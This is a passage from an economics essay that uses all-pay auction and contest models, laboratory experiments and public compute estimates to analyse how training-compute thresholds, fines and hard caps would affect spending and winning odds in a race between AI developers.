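| $4 billion | 92.5% | 17.8% | 82% | $0.9 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Above $5 billion | 0 | 0 | 50% | $0.45 billion | $0.45 billion |

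(Own calculations for a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP; the spending figures are averages.)

A $4 billion notch cuts training by more than four-fifths, but the developers spend more in total because the leader keeps paying to cross the threshold and train slightly more than a rival that stays at it. Above $5 billion, neither developer crosses, and the notch works exactly like a hard cap.

David Sacks objected that a 10²⁵ threshold would burden small developers and favour well-funded laboratories. For that burden to hold back developers in the race, K would have to be in the billions. The objection is much more plausible for companies outside the race, since the developer with the $30 million plan would cut its run by a quarter to avoid little more than $1 million in costs. A threshold low enough to catch such companies may reduce their training without affecting the frontier.

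### Penalties that grow with the excess

Legislators could also charge developers more the further they go past the limit. Economists call such a limit a soft cap. In US baseball, for example, a team whose payroll exceeds a set amount pays a luxury tax in proportion to the excess. Kaplan and Wettstein (2006), in *Caps on Political Lobbying: Comment*, argued that if rivals face the same costs and the penalty rises smoothly, a soft cap changes neither their odds of winning nor the total they spend.

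In their argument, each rival chooses its total outlay, penalties included. Both face the same penalty schedule, so the rival with the larger outlay also makes the larger bid. The contest in outlays is therefore the same as the original contest, and a penalty only changes how much training each outlay buys.

Suppose developers pay a fine of one dollar for every dollar they spend on training above $1 billion. The laggard still spends at most $6 billion, but this now buys only $3.5 billion of training. The leader still spends $3 billion on average, including about $1 billion on fines, and still wins 70 per cent of the time. Total training falls from $4.8 billion to about $3.1 billion, and the government collects the difference (own calculation). The fine therefore helps a regulator who wants smaller models, but it reduces the money wasted on rivalry only if the government uses the fines well.

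Che and Gale replied that rivals often have different costs, and that a soft cap can then narrow the gap between them. They call a change in costs an "equalizing shift" if, for every amount the weaker rival might spend on a bid, the stronger rival must pay at least as much as before to match that bid. They prove that such a shift never lowers the rivals' total expected cost, and that it raises the total if the stronger rival must pay more than before to match the weaker rival's highest bid.

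Whether a penalty has this effect depends on its form. Che and Gale agree that a fine is neutral even between lobbyists with unequal costs, because a lobbyist who raises money easily also finds the fine easier to pay. A penalty such as prison hurts both equally, so it reduces the stronger lobbyist's proportional advantage and makes the contest closer and more expensive.

In AI, even a fine can narrow the gap if the leader's advantage is cheaper chips. Suppose a unit of training costs the laggard $1 and the leader 80 cents, and the prize is still worth $10 billion to the leader and $6 billion to the laggard. Without a fine, the leader wins 76 per cent of the time and the two spend $3.84 billion in total. If each must pay a fine of $1 for every unit beyond the first billion, the leader's cost advantage shrinks, because cheaper chips don't reduce the fine. The leader then wins 73 per cent of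 the time, and the total cost, including fines, rises to $4.22 billion, although the amount of training falls by about a third (own calculation). If the leader's advantage were cheaper capital instead, each dollar of the fine would also cost it only 80 cents, and neither the odds nor the total cost would change.

Che and Gale also consider rivals who respond to a cap on money by working harder in other ways. The cap hurts whoever relied more on money. A soft cap on training compute would similarly hurt a leader that wins through very large runs, and push it towards better algorithms or data. If the laggard relies more on large runs because the leader has better researchers, the same cap would widen the gap.

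The judge may also have a favourite. Pastine and Pastine (2013), in *Soft Money and Campaign Finance Reform*, add a politician who prefers one lobbyist's policy, so the other lobbyist has to outspend the favourite by some margin to win. A soft cap then affects the result even when both lobbyists have the same costs. A loose cap makes the outsider less likely to win, because it raises costs only for the outsider, who needs the larger bid. A tight cap raises costs for both, but proportionally more for the favourite, which restores some of the outsider's chance of winning. In AI, the favourite would be a developer with an advantage that exists before anyone spends anything, such as customers who are reluctant to switch. A soft cap would protect that developer, and a loose one might protect it more than a tight one.

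Kaplan and Wettstein are right about rivals with equal costs and an impartial judge, and Che and Gale show what changes when costs differ, so they disagree less than they seem to. Both pairs include penalties and substitute efforts in total spending. AI developers may therefore train smaller models even if a soft cap makes them spend more in total.

### Do training runs gather below the thresholds?

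If the thresholds held developers back, many training runs should fall just below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP and few just above. Public estimates don't show this pattern, but they are too rough to rule it out.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Six of them, including Mistral Large and Inflection-2, have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵, the range that a $5 million notch would empty. All six came out before the European duties began in August 2025, so they are more useful as a baseline than as evidence that developers ignore the duties. Epoch AI also lists 22 models that it thinks fall below the threshold, though it can't be sure.

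For many models, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A $5 million notch would create a gap only a factor of 1.7 wide, which errors of that size would fill in. Inflection-2.5's developer said the model used 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute, which implies about 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Because the model outperforms an older one known to have used 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI reasonably entered that figure instead, which moved Inflection-2.5 across the threshold.

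The earliest model on the list to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP is xAI's Grok-3, at about 4.6 × 10²⁶. It came out in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the executive order that had set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. xAI went far past the threshold even though it must have done much of the training while the order was still in force.

Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP fits better with the idea that models gather just below the threshold. But some used much less, and a developer that only wanted to avoid the reporting duties would train right up to the threshold. Anthropic has also asked legislators to lower it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a 10²⁵ threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more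 efficiently. A company that kept its runs small to escape regulation would be unlikely to ask for this. McCandlish attributes much recent progress to better algorithms.

Developers have had good commercial reasons to keep training runs small. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new reinforcement learning methods let developers cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a $20 million pretraining run followed by $2 million of training with the new methods does as well as a $200 million run followed by the older methods. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a larger model, but this would have taken more experiments, data and time, and it was under pressure from competitors. Smaller models are also cheaper to run for customers.

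These pressures can produce a cluster even without a legal threshold. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, or about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That figure is well above the European threshold and well below the American ones.

Better disclosure would help, but reported figures depend on how developers count compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that unclear counting rules create loopholes. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to measure a run, based on either the hardware or the model's size, and find that "cumulative" compute in the EU's AI Act still needs clarification. A developer slightly over the threshold might find it easier to leave some synthetic data out of the count than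 to train less. Reported figures would then cluster below the threshold even though the actual runs did not.

The number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP can also be compared with forecasts. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) extrapolates to between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028, with a median of 81, and Epoch AI projects more than 200 by 2030. A count well below these might mean that the duties deter developers, but better algorithms would also lower the count. There would be stronger evidence of deterrence if runs between 1 and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP became rarer after August 2025 while runs around 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, where no new duty begins, did not.

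## Locate a hard cap relative to what the laggard would spend

Developers can pay to cross a notch but not to exceed a hard cap, so a hard cap's effect on the race depends on how high it is. That height is best judged against the laggard's prize value, v₂, which is what winning is worth to the laggard. Without a cap, the laggard never spends more than v₂, and the leader never needs to. Let m be the most that either may spend on training. If m is above v₂, the cap changes nothing. If m is below v₂, Che and Gale show that the outcome depends on whether m is above or below half of v₂. In the running example, v₂ is $6 billion, so the dividing line is $3 billion.

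### A cap above half the laggard's prize value

If the cap is $4 billion, a developer that would have drawn a budget between $4 billion and $6 billion now spends exactly $4 billion, so the two developers may tie there. Spending $3.9 billion then makes little sense, because a developer that does so loses to any rival at the cap, and another $0.1 billion would turn those losses into ties. Both lotteries therefore have a gap just below the cap, beginning at a budget g.

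Below g the earlier reasoning still holds, so the probability that the leader spends b or less is still L(b) = b/6, in billions. The laggard's average gain must be zero at the cap too, where it beats a leader that spends g or less and ties with a leader at the cap:

6 × [L(g) + ½ × (1 − L(g))] − m = 0.

Since L(g) = g/6, this gives g = 2m − 6, which is 2 when the cap m is 4. The leader trains at the cap two-thirds of the time and otherwise spends an amount spread evenly between zero and $2 billion. The laggard stays out 40 per cent of the time, as before, trains at the cap 40 per cent of the time, and spends up to $2 billion the remaining 20 per cent.

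The cap doesn't change average spending. The leader spends ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 4 = 3 and the laggard 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.8, and the leader still wins 70 per cent of the time. Che and Gale prove that this holds for every cap between v₂/2 and v₂. The cap rules out the largest budgets but raises middling ones, and the two effects cancel.

Such a cap still matters to a regulator who worries about large models. It rules out spending above $4 billion but makes runs at that limit much more common: at least one developer spends exactly $4 billion 80 per cent of the time, whereas without the cap at least one spends that much or more 47 per cent of the time (own calculation).

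### A cap below half

If the cap is lowered to $2.8 billion and both developers train at it, they tie, and the laggard expects to gain 6/2 − 2.8 = 0.2. The laggard can guarantee itself at least this expected gain by training at the cap, because the leader can't spend more. The leader can likewise guarantee itself at least 10/2 − 2.8 = 2.2, and neither will accept a plan that it expects to earn less.

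That rules out lotteries that include budgets close to zero. A tiny budget almost never wins unless the rival sometimes spends exactly nothing, and, as before, the two developers can't both sometimes spend nothing. Lotteries that start somewhere between zero and the cap fail for the same reason as in the uncapped race. The only remaining plan is for both to spend $2.8 billion every time.

The leader's average spending falls from $3 billion to $2.8 billion, and the laggard's rises from $1.8 billion to $2.8 billion. Total spending rises from $4.8 billion to $5.6 billion, even though the law only restricts spending.

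The leader accounts for only a small part of this effect. It used to spend more than $2.8 billion about half the time, and now it can't. The laggard reacts far more strongly because it had been holding back for fear of being outspent. A $4 billion cap doesn't remove that fear, because the laggard would lose $1 billion on average by matching a leader that always trained at the cap. With a $2.8 billion cap, matching even such a leader pays, so the laggard no longer stays out.

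Tightening the cap from $3.1 billion to $2.9 billion would make total spending jump from $4.8 billion to $5.8 billion. At exactly $3 billion, the laggard breaks even on a tie and may spend the full cap anywhere from 60 to 100 per cent of the time, so total spending could be anywhere from $4.8 billion to $6 billion.

| Cap | Leader's average spending | Laggard's average spending | Total | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's expected gain | Laggard's expected gain | Average size of the larger budget |
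|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 70% | 4 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 70% | 4 | 0 | 3.4 |
| 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 50% | 2.2 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 50% | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 4 | 2 | 1 |

(Own calculations from Che and Gale's formulas, in billions of dollars.)

The laggard prefers any cap below $3 billion to none. Under such a cap, the leader loses its 70 per cent chance of winning, but it saves more money the lower the cap is, and below $1 billion the saving is worth more than the lost advantage. A leader that opposes a cap of $2.8 billion might therefore support one of $500 million. However, if the laggard's prize value were less than half the leader's, no cap would leave the leader better off.

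### Less than a factor of two

When the cap is below v₂/2, total spending is 2m. That exceeds the uncapped total of v₂(v₁ + v₂)/(2v₁) only if

m > v₂(v₁ + v₂)/(4v₁).

With prize values of 10 and 6, the right-hand side is 2.4. A cap between $2.4 billion and $3 billion therefore intensifies the race, while a cap below $2.4 billion reduces total spending.

The top of this range divided by the bottom is 2v₁/(v₁ + v₂). For equal rivals the ratio is 1, so there is no such range. The ratio grows as the laggard weakens, but it never reaches 2, because v₂ is always above zero. In the example it is 1.25. The same ratio limits how much a cap can raise total spending, so the worst cap in the example raises it by just under 25 per cent, and no cap in this model can double it.

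The bottom of the range is also always above a quarter of v₂. A cap can therefore raise total spending only if the laggard's prize value is between two and four times the cost of training at the cap (own calculation). Checking this doesn't require knowing anything about the leader.

### The range in FLOP

At the earlier estimate of $225 million per 10²⁶ FLOP, the $2.4 billion to $3 billion range corresponds to about 1.07 × 10²⁷ to 1.33 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The table puts the proposed ceilings on the same scale, along with two enacted thresholds treated as if they were hard caps. It assumes that each developer makes a single run, since a ceiling on one run doesn't limit a developer that can make several.

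| Ceiling | Cost of a run at the ceiling | Total spending by both |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP: Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $2.25 million | $4.5 million |
| 10²⁵: EU threshold as a hard cap | $22.5 million | $45 million |
| 10²⁶: California threshold as a hard cap | $225 million | $450 million |
| 10²⁷: Aguirre | $2.25 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 1.07 × 10²⁷ to 1.33 × 10²⁷ | $2.4 billion to $3 billion | $4.8 billion to $6 billion |
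| 1.33 × 10²⁷ to 2.67 × 10²⁷ | $3 billion to $6 billion | $4.8 billion |

(Own calculations for prize values of $10 billion and $6 billion.)

The lowest ceiling is about a thousandth of the level needed to intensify the race. It could raise spending only if the laggard valued winning at between $4.5 million and $9 million, and everyone in the frontier race has more than that at stake. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* deliberately sets the ceiling low, on the grounds that nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous. It would also require official approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Even DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been illegal under the agreement.

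*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a prominent American bill from Sanders and Casar, is not in the table because it defines superintelligence by what a system can do, including whether it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and reviews in place. During the pause, the work it covered would in effect be capped at zero, which is as far from the intensifying range as a cap can be.

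Aguirre's ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP is much closer to the range in which a cap raises total spending. In the example it falls just below that range, and total spending drops from $4.8 billion to $4.5 billion. The same ceiling would raise the total if the leader valued winning at more than $12 billion and the laggard still valued it at $6 billion. It would also raise the total if the price of compute were between $240 million and $300 million per 10²⁶ FLOP, and the lower figure is only 7 per cent above the estimated price.

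Nobody knows the price of compute precisely enough for a regulator to aim for the intensifying range or be sure of missing it. The earlier estimates for 10²⁶ FLOP ran from $120 million to $560 million and assumed rented chips. A developer that buys its chips may pay less. *An International Agreement* puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,000 each. Over four years of constant use, that comes to about 90 cents an hour before electricity, buildings and staff. At that rate, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost roughly $100 million, and the intensifying range would move up to between 2.4 × 10²⁷ and 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP (own calculation). The uncertainty about price alone is several times wider than the range.

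The prize values matter more, and they are probably too low. By the quick test, a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP intensifies the race only if the laggard values winning at between $4.5 billion and $9 billion. A company that spends almost $10 billion a quarter on computing, as Anthropic does, presumably values leadership at more than $9 billion, even if some of that spending serves customers. If the true values were $100 billion and $60 billion, the range of caps that intensify the race would begin a little above 10²⁸ FLOP, at least ten times the size of the frontier runs of 2026. The caps now under discussion would then all reduce spending. The risk would come from a more generous cap, which a legislature might choose because it seemed to leave companies plenty of room.

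### When levelling fails to raise spending

The rise in spending depends on there being two clearly unequal rivals. In *Bid Costs and Endogenous Bid Caps*, Gavious, Moldovanu and Sela (2002) study bidders who know how much they value the prize but not how much their rivals do. They find that if each extra unit of effort costs no more than the last, no cap raises the average bid, however many bidders there are.

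Olszewski and Siegel (2016), in *Bid Caps in Contests*, explain the apparent contradiction with Che and Gale by the competition each bidder faces, which is a better explanation than private information. In Che and Gale's auction, the laggard faces a strong rival and the leader faces a weak one, so a slight tightening of the cap can bring the laggard in all at once while the leader barely changes its behavior. The bidders in Gavious and colleagues' model are alike before they learn their values, so they all face the same competition and no group switches suddenly. The same happens in a contest with a great many bidders, even if they differ and know each other's values, because each faces nearly the same competition. There too, Olszewski and Siegel find that a cap lowers total bids unless the cost of effort rises steeply.

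The frontier race has a handful of developers of visibly different strength, which is closer to Che and Gale's case. A cap may also fail to reduce effort when one developer has private information. In *Common-value All-pay Auctions with Asymmetric Information and Bid Caps*, Einy, Haimanko and colleagues model two players competing for a prize that is worth the same to both, but one player knows more about its value. Loose caps leave expected effort unchanged and some tighter ones raise it, just as when the players value the prize differently. In AI, a developer that knew better than its rival how profitable the next model would be could be in the leader's position.

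Luck weakens the effect considerably. Fu, Wu and Zhu (2023), in *Bid Caps in Noisy Contests*, study contests in which the higher bid doesn't guarantee a win, and conclude that a designer who wants the highest total should set no cap. The simple Tullock contest used earlier for repeated runs shows why. If a cap holds each developer to $2 billion in total, the laggard's spending rises only from $1.41 billion to $1.46 billion, and the total falls from $3.75 billion to $3.46 billion (own calculation). The laggard was already competing without the cap, because the leader's larger budget improved the leader's odds but didn't guarantee a win, so the laggard had no reason to raise its spending all the way to the cap. Larger training runs also sometimes produce the worse model, which is a strong reason not to expect a cap to cause a surge in spending.

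A head start can have the same result. Pastine and Pastine (2006) find that when the judge favours one side, tightening a binding cap always reduces expected spending. In repeated races, a cap may instead increase spending. Megidish and Sela (2014), in *Caps in Sequential Contests*, show that caps can raise total bids when two players compete for two identical prizes, one after the other.

Legislators must also choose a cap without knowing what the prize is worth to each developer, and those values may change while the law is in force. Matejka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere (2002), in *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, take Che and Gale's auction and average spending over the prize values that two lobbyists might have. If every value up to some maximum is equally likely, a lower cap always reduces expected spending.

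Suppose a regulator knows only that each developer's prize value is somewhere between zero and $20 billion. A cap of $2.8 billion would raise total spending for about one pair of values in ten, including $10 billion and $6 billion. It would lower spending for about 41 per cent of pairs and make no difference on average for the rest. Expected total spending would fall from $5.6 billion to $3.8 billion (own calculation). Matejka and colleagues conclude that legislators needn't worry much about Che and Gale's effect. That seems right for a regulator who knows so little, but one with good evidence that the laggard's prize value was about three times the cost of a capped run should worry more.

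They go further and argue that the best cap is zero. But they treat all the bidders' spending as waste, whereas money spent on training also produces models that people use.

### Capped auctions in the laboratory

Che and Gale had little direct evidence for their prediction. They pointed out that spending on congressional races had doubled since the United States began to limit campaign contributions in the 1970s, but conceded that much else had changed and that donors could get around the limits.

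*Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants* (Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech, 2022) tested it with 240 participants at the University of Bonn. In each round, a strong player who valued the prize at 180 tokens met a weak player who valued it at 60. Some groups could bid up to 200 tokens, a limit that in theory constrains nobody. Others had a cap of 29, just under half the weak player's prize value. Everyone played 40 rounds and changed roles halfway through. The main results exclude the first ten rounds in each role to give people time to learn.

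| | Predicted, no effective cap | Observed | Predicted, cap of 29 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong player's average bid | 30 | 33.3 | 29 | 25.2 |
| Weak player's average bid | 10 | 12.4 | 29 | 20.2 |
| Total | 40 | 45.7 | 58 | 45.4 |

The weak players bid more aggressively under the cap, as the theory predicts. But total bids didn't change, whereas Che and Gale's model predicts a 45 per cent rise. Part of the reason is that people bid too much without the cap. With the cap, the theory predicts that both players always bid the limit, so any mistake can only lower the total. Over the whole experiment, weak players bid zero in 22 per cent of rounds under the cap, although bidding the limit of 29 would have earned them more on average. Llorente-Saguer and colleagues show that a dislike of risk or losses can't explain why both weak and strong players sometimes gave up.

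A looser cap of 53 should have left average spending unchanged, but the total came out at 52.8 rather than 45.7. With only six independent groups for each version of the game, that difference was not statistically significant, and the experiment could also have missed a modest rise under the strict cap.

Students playing for a few euros are poor stand-ins for companies that spend billions and employ people to work out their best response. Still, a cap probably does embolden the laggard, and the experiment supports that part of Che and Gale's account much better than the prediction that total spending rises. That rise depends on the leader staying at the limit, and it is predicted to be only 17 per cent in the AI example, so fairly small departures from the theory would cancel it.

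### More spending and faster progress

Che and Gale remark that limits on research and development spending could raise total spending and "shorten the expected time to innovation". For AI, higher total spending would not necessarily shorten that time, because the effect depends on whether progress comes from the largest training run or from everyone's combined work.

If progress means the best model anyone has trained, the cap slows it. Without a cap, the larger of the two budgets averages $3.6 billion. Under the cap it is always $2.8 billion, so the biggest model shrinks by more than a fifth even though total spending rises by a sixth. Any intensifying cap shrinks the biggest model on average, because the cap is below v₂/2 and the larger budget in the uncapped race averages v₂/2 + v₂²/(6v₁) (own calculation).

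Che and Gale's remark is more plausible for discoveries that either developer might make, such as a better training method. Diminishing returns then strengthen their case. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that each increase in raw compute adds much less capability than the one before, so even companies that scale up far faster than others end up with little advantage. If research works similarly, a billion dollars achieves more when spent by a laggard that would otherwise have stayed out than when added to a leader's large budget.

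Suppose that a developer's expected number of discoveries is proportional to the square root of its spending. The cap of $2.8 billion then raises the two developers' combined spending by 17 per cent and their combined discoveries by 28 per cent. A cap of $2 billion cuts combined spending by a sixth but still raises discoveries by 8 per cent. The cap reduces discoveries only if it is below about $1.7 billion (own calculation). The square root is only an illustration, and duplicate discoveries by two developers working in secret would lower these figures.

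Diminishing returns in research amount to convex costs, because each further unit of output costs more than the last. Gavious and colleagues and Olszewski and Siegel both found that caps lower effort in large contests, with an exception for convex costs. In one of Olszewski and Siegel's examples, half of a large population can win a prize, and effort beyond a quarter of a unit costs four times as much as effort below it. Without a cap, the stronger half each put in 5/16 of a unit and the rest put in nothing. With a cap of a quarter of a unit, two-thirds of the population go to the limit. Average effort rises by about 7 per cent, while its average cost falls by a third. The published version of their paper, *Bid caps in large contests*, proves that a hard cap always lowers total costs in such contests, whether or not it raises total effort. A regulator who tracked only companies' spending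 could therefore think that a cap had slowed the race when research output had risen.

Very low caps reduce spending, but they may slow algorithmic progress by much less. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past improvements in AI algorithms and estimates how many researchers could still have found under a given limit on compute. The compute these improvements needed varies over many orders of magnitude, so even doubling a cap changes the count only slightly. The paper concludes that caps may slow algorithmic progress but are unlikely to slow it dramatically without other measures. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would cut training spending in the example by 99.9 per cent, but nothing in the catalogue suggests that the search for better algorithms would shrink in proportion.

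## Ask what decides the race when everyone trains at the limit

Under a cap of $2 billion, well below half the laggard's prize value, both developers in the example train at the limit and tie. Che and Gale's model breaks ties with a coin toss, so the leader has only even odds of winning.

Customers and governments choosing between two models trained with the same compute compare them rather than pick at random. Szech (2015), in *Tie-breaks and bid-caps in all-pay auctions*, recalls the 1896 Olympics, where the weightlifters Launceston Elliot and Viggo Jensen lifted the same top weight and the jury preferred Jensen for his style. In a capped AI race, something other than compute must likewise break the tie, and developers will take it into account before they decide whether to compete at all.

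### When one side is likelier to win a tie

Szech keeps Che and Gale's auction but lets the leader win a tie with any probability α. If both developers train at a cap of 2, the leader expects to gain 10α − 2 and the laggard 6(1 − α) − 2, in billions. When α is between 20 and 67 per cent, both amounts are positive, so both developers always train at the limit and the leader wins the race with probability α.

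Above 67 per cent, the laggard would lose money if it always matched the leader, so it usually stays out. The leader's overall chance of winning then jumps to 90 per cent and keeps rising.

| Leader's chance of winning a tie | Laggard stays out | Leader wins the race | Total average spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | never | 50% | $4 billion |
| 60% | never | 60% | $4 billion |
| 70% | 73% | 92% | $2.4 billion |
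| 80% | 78% | 95% | $2.1 billion |
| 100% | 80% | 97% | $1.9 billion |

(Own calculations from Szech's formulas, for a cap of $2 billion.)

The laggard starts to drop out when the leader's share of ties reaches 1 − m/v₂, a threshold that rises as the cap falls. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, which costs about $225 million to reach, the laggard keeps training at the limit until the leader wins 96 per cent of ties, because even a small chance of a $6 billion prize justifies the cost.

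Szech also looks for the combination of cap and tie-breaker that produces the most effort. In the example, this is a cap of $3.75 billion with the leader winning 37.5 per cent of ties, which brings total spending to $7.5 billion. When each side wins half the ties, the highest total a cap can produce is $6 billion. Spending under any given cap is lowest when the leader wins every tie, and it is then always below the uncapped total. The surge in spending under a $2.8 billion cap therefore depends on ties being settled by a coin toss. If the leader won every tie, the same cap would cut total spending from $4.8 billion to $2.5 billion (own calculation).

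This effect has the same direction even when the highest effort doesn't always win. In *Optimal tie-breaking rules*, Goel and Goyal (2023) study contests with an element of chance and find that both players put in less effort as ties become more likely to go to the stronger player.

### A head start under a cap

One developer may also be ahead before either spends anything on training. Suppose the leader has a head start h of 0.5, meaning its model does as well as one from a rival that spent $500 million more on training. The leader then wins whenever both train at the limit, so exact ties there no longer occur.

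Under a cap m, the laggard can't spend more than m, so the leader can guarantee a win by spending m − h. With a cap of 2, that is 1.5 (strictly, slightly more), which leaves the leader with 10 − 1.5 = 8.5. The laggard can't guarantee itself any gain, and its expected gain is zero, as in the uncapped race.

A laggard that spends b wins if the leader spends less than b − 0.5. If L(x) is the probability that the leader spends x or less, then

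6 × L(b − 0.5) − b = 0, so L(x) = (x + 0.5)/6.

The leader therefore spends nothing about 8 per cent of the time and some amount below 1.5 another 25 per cent. The remaining two-thirds of the time it spends 1.5. The leader must also gain 8.5 from every budget it uses. If G(b) is the probability that the laggard spends b or less,

10 × G(x + 0.5) − x = 8.5, so G(0.5) = 0.85.

The laggard could never win by spending less than 0.5, so it stays out 85 per cent of the time. When it enters, it spends 1.25 on average and wins about 21 per cent of the time. Its overall chance of winning is 0.15 × 0.21, or 3 per cent, and the leader's is 97 per cent.

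Pastine and Pastine (2009), in *Comment on: Electoral Contests, Incumbency Advantages, and Campaign Finance*, give the general formula for the side with the head start. In the notation used here, its chance of winning is

1 − (m² − h²)/(2v₁v₂).

Without a cap, the laggard's own maximum of 6 replaces m, and a leader with the head start wins 70.2 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent when both start equal. The head start therefore makes almost no difference without a cap, but is nearly decisive under one.

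| Cap | Equal starts: leader wins | Equal starts: total spending | Head start of 0.5: leader wins | Head start of 0.5: total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 4.8 | 70% | 4.3 |
| 4 | 70% | 4.8 | 87% | 3.0 |
| 2.8 | 50% | 5.6 | 94% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 50% | 4 | 97% | 1.4 |
| 0.225 (10²⁶ FLOP) | 50% | 0.45 | 100% | 0 |

(Own calculations, in billions of dollars.)

The size of the head start hardly matters under a cap of 2, since even a one-dollar head start gives the leader about 97 per cent. It matters more under a very tight cap, because the other developer can't overcome a head start larger than the cap. In the last row, neither developer spends anything on the rivalry, though both would presumably still train models to sell.

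Prize values also stop mattering much under a cap. If the laggard has the head start of 0.5, the leader still wins 70 per cent of the time without a cap, because it can exceed the laggard's effort by the necessary margin. Under a cap of 2 it can't, and the laggard wins 97 per cent of the time (own calculation).

### When a tighter cap reverses the result

This literature began with elections, where voters may favour the incumbent before anyone campaigns. In *Electoral Contests*, Meirowitz (2006) concluded that a cap can raise or lower the disadvantaged candidate's chance of winning. In the version published in 2008, two candidates who differ only in how easily they raise money tie at the cap, and the weaker fundraiser benefits if voters break ties in that candidate's favour. Meirowitz also showed that a cap smaller than a candidate's head start ends all competition. Pastine and Pastine's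 comment finds that the caps in between always help the candidate voters initially preferred, however slight the preference.

That result assumes that a dollar buys both candidates the same amount of support. Pastine and Pastine (2012), in *Incumbency advantage and political campaign spending limits*, drop this assumption because challengers often gain more from campaigning than incumbents whom voters already know. They find that a cap helps the challenger only if the cap is moderate, the challenger spends more effectively and the incumbent's head start is small, while a tighter cap helps the incumbent.

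Suppose the leader keeps its head start of 0.5, but better methods make each dollar of the laggard's training count for $1.20. At a cap of 3, the laggard can reach 3.6 and the leader 3.5, but at a cap of 2, the laggard can reach 2.4 and the leader 2.5. The laggard's chance of winning is 36 per cent without a cap, 94 per cent at a cap of 3 and 4 per cent at a cap of 2 (own calculation). The favourite changes at a cap of 2.5, where the laggard's better methods exactly offset the head start.

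Someone judging a proposed cap can therefore start by asking which developer would have the better AI system if both trained at the limit. In this model, that developer becomes the strong favourite, even if it was behind before the cap. A laggard that asks for a moderate cap may regret it if the legislature later tightens the limit.

A cap may shape the whole race even if no models are trained at the limit. In the 97 per cent case, the leader stops at $1.5 billion and the laggard usually stays out. Pastine and Pastine make this point about Canadian federal elections, where 89 per cent of candidates in 1997 and 2000 spent less than nine-tenths of the legal limit. In the model, the same pattern can arise when limits matter a great deal, so it doesn't show that they rarely mattered, as some observers had concluded. Regulators who find few training runs near a compute cap should likewise be slow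 to call it harmless.

These swings are too extreme to take literally, because they come from a contest in which whoever has the slightest advantage always wins. In the simple Tullock contest, where more effort only improves the odds, a leader with a head start of 0.5 wins 62.5 per cent of the time without a cap. A legal cap of $1 billion on each developer's total spending lowers the leader's chance to 60 per cent, but a cap of $225 million raises it to 76 per cent (own calculation). Pastine and Pastine note the same reversal for this kind of contest. Luck makes the effect of a head start much smaller, but a tight enough cap still favours whoever has one.

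### Ties and tie-breakers in the laboratory

*Contests with Incumbency Advantages* (Otsubo, 2012) tested the smallest possible head start, in which the incumbent's only advantage was that it won ties. At the University of Jena, 256 students played 60 rounds each, half as incumbents and half as challengers, against a randomly chosen opponent in each round. The prize was worth the same to both players, either 15 or 20 points, and neither could spend more than a cap of 8 or 13.

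| Prize | Cap | Incumbent wins, predicted | Incumbent wins, observed | Challenger's average spending, predicted | Challenger's average spending, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 13 | 60% | 71% | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 15 | 8 | 84% | 87% | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 13 | 78% | 81% | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 8 | 91% | 89% | 1.8 | 2.1 |

(Results from the last 30 rounds.)

Tightening the cap helped the incumbent at both prize levels, as the theory predicts. Under the looser cap, incumbents did better than predicted because many challengers stayed out. With a prize of 15 and a cap of 13, challengers stayed out 38 per cent of the time, almost twice the predicted 20 per cent. Individual players often departed from the predicted lotteries, so the theory describes average behaviour better than individual behaviour.

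The Bonn experiment by Llorente-Saguer and colleagues tested tie-breakers that favour the weaker side. The strong player valued the prize three times as highly as the weak one. Under the strict cap of 29, strong players bid exactly the limit 84 per cent of the time and weak players 68 per cent, so ties were common. Under the looser cap of 53, the experimenters varied how often the strong player won ties. The strong player won about 75 per cent of contests when ties were split evenly, 46 per cent when it won one tie in six, and 33 per cent when it won none (own calculation from the average bids and payoffs). The theory predicts a steeper fall, from 83 per cent to 19 and then 13.

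Total bids did not change significantly, although in theory they should have doubled when the strong player won one tie in six. As the tie-breaking rule became more favourable to weak players, they bid more, but strong players bid less. The experiments therefore support the theory's prediction about who wins much better than its prediction about how much the players spend.

### What could break a tie between AI developers

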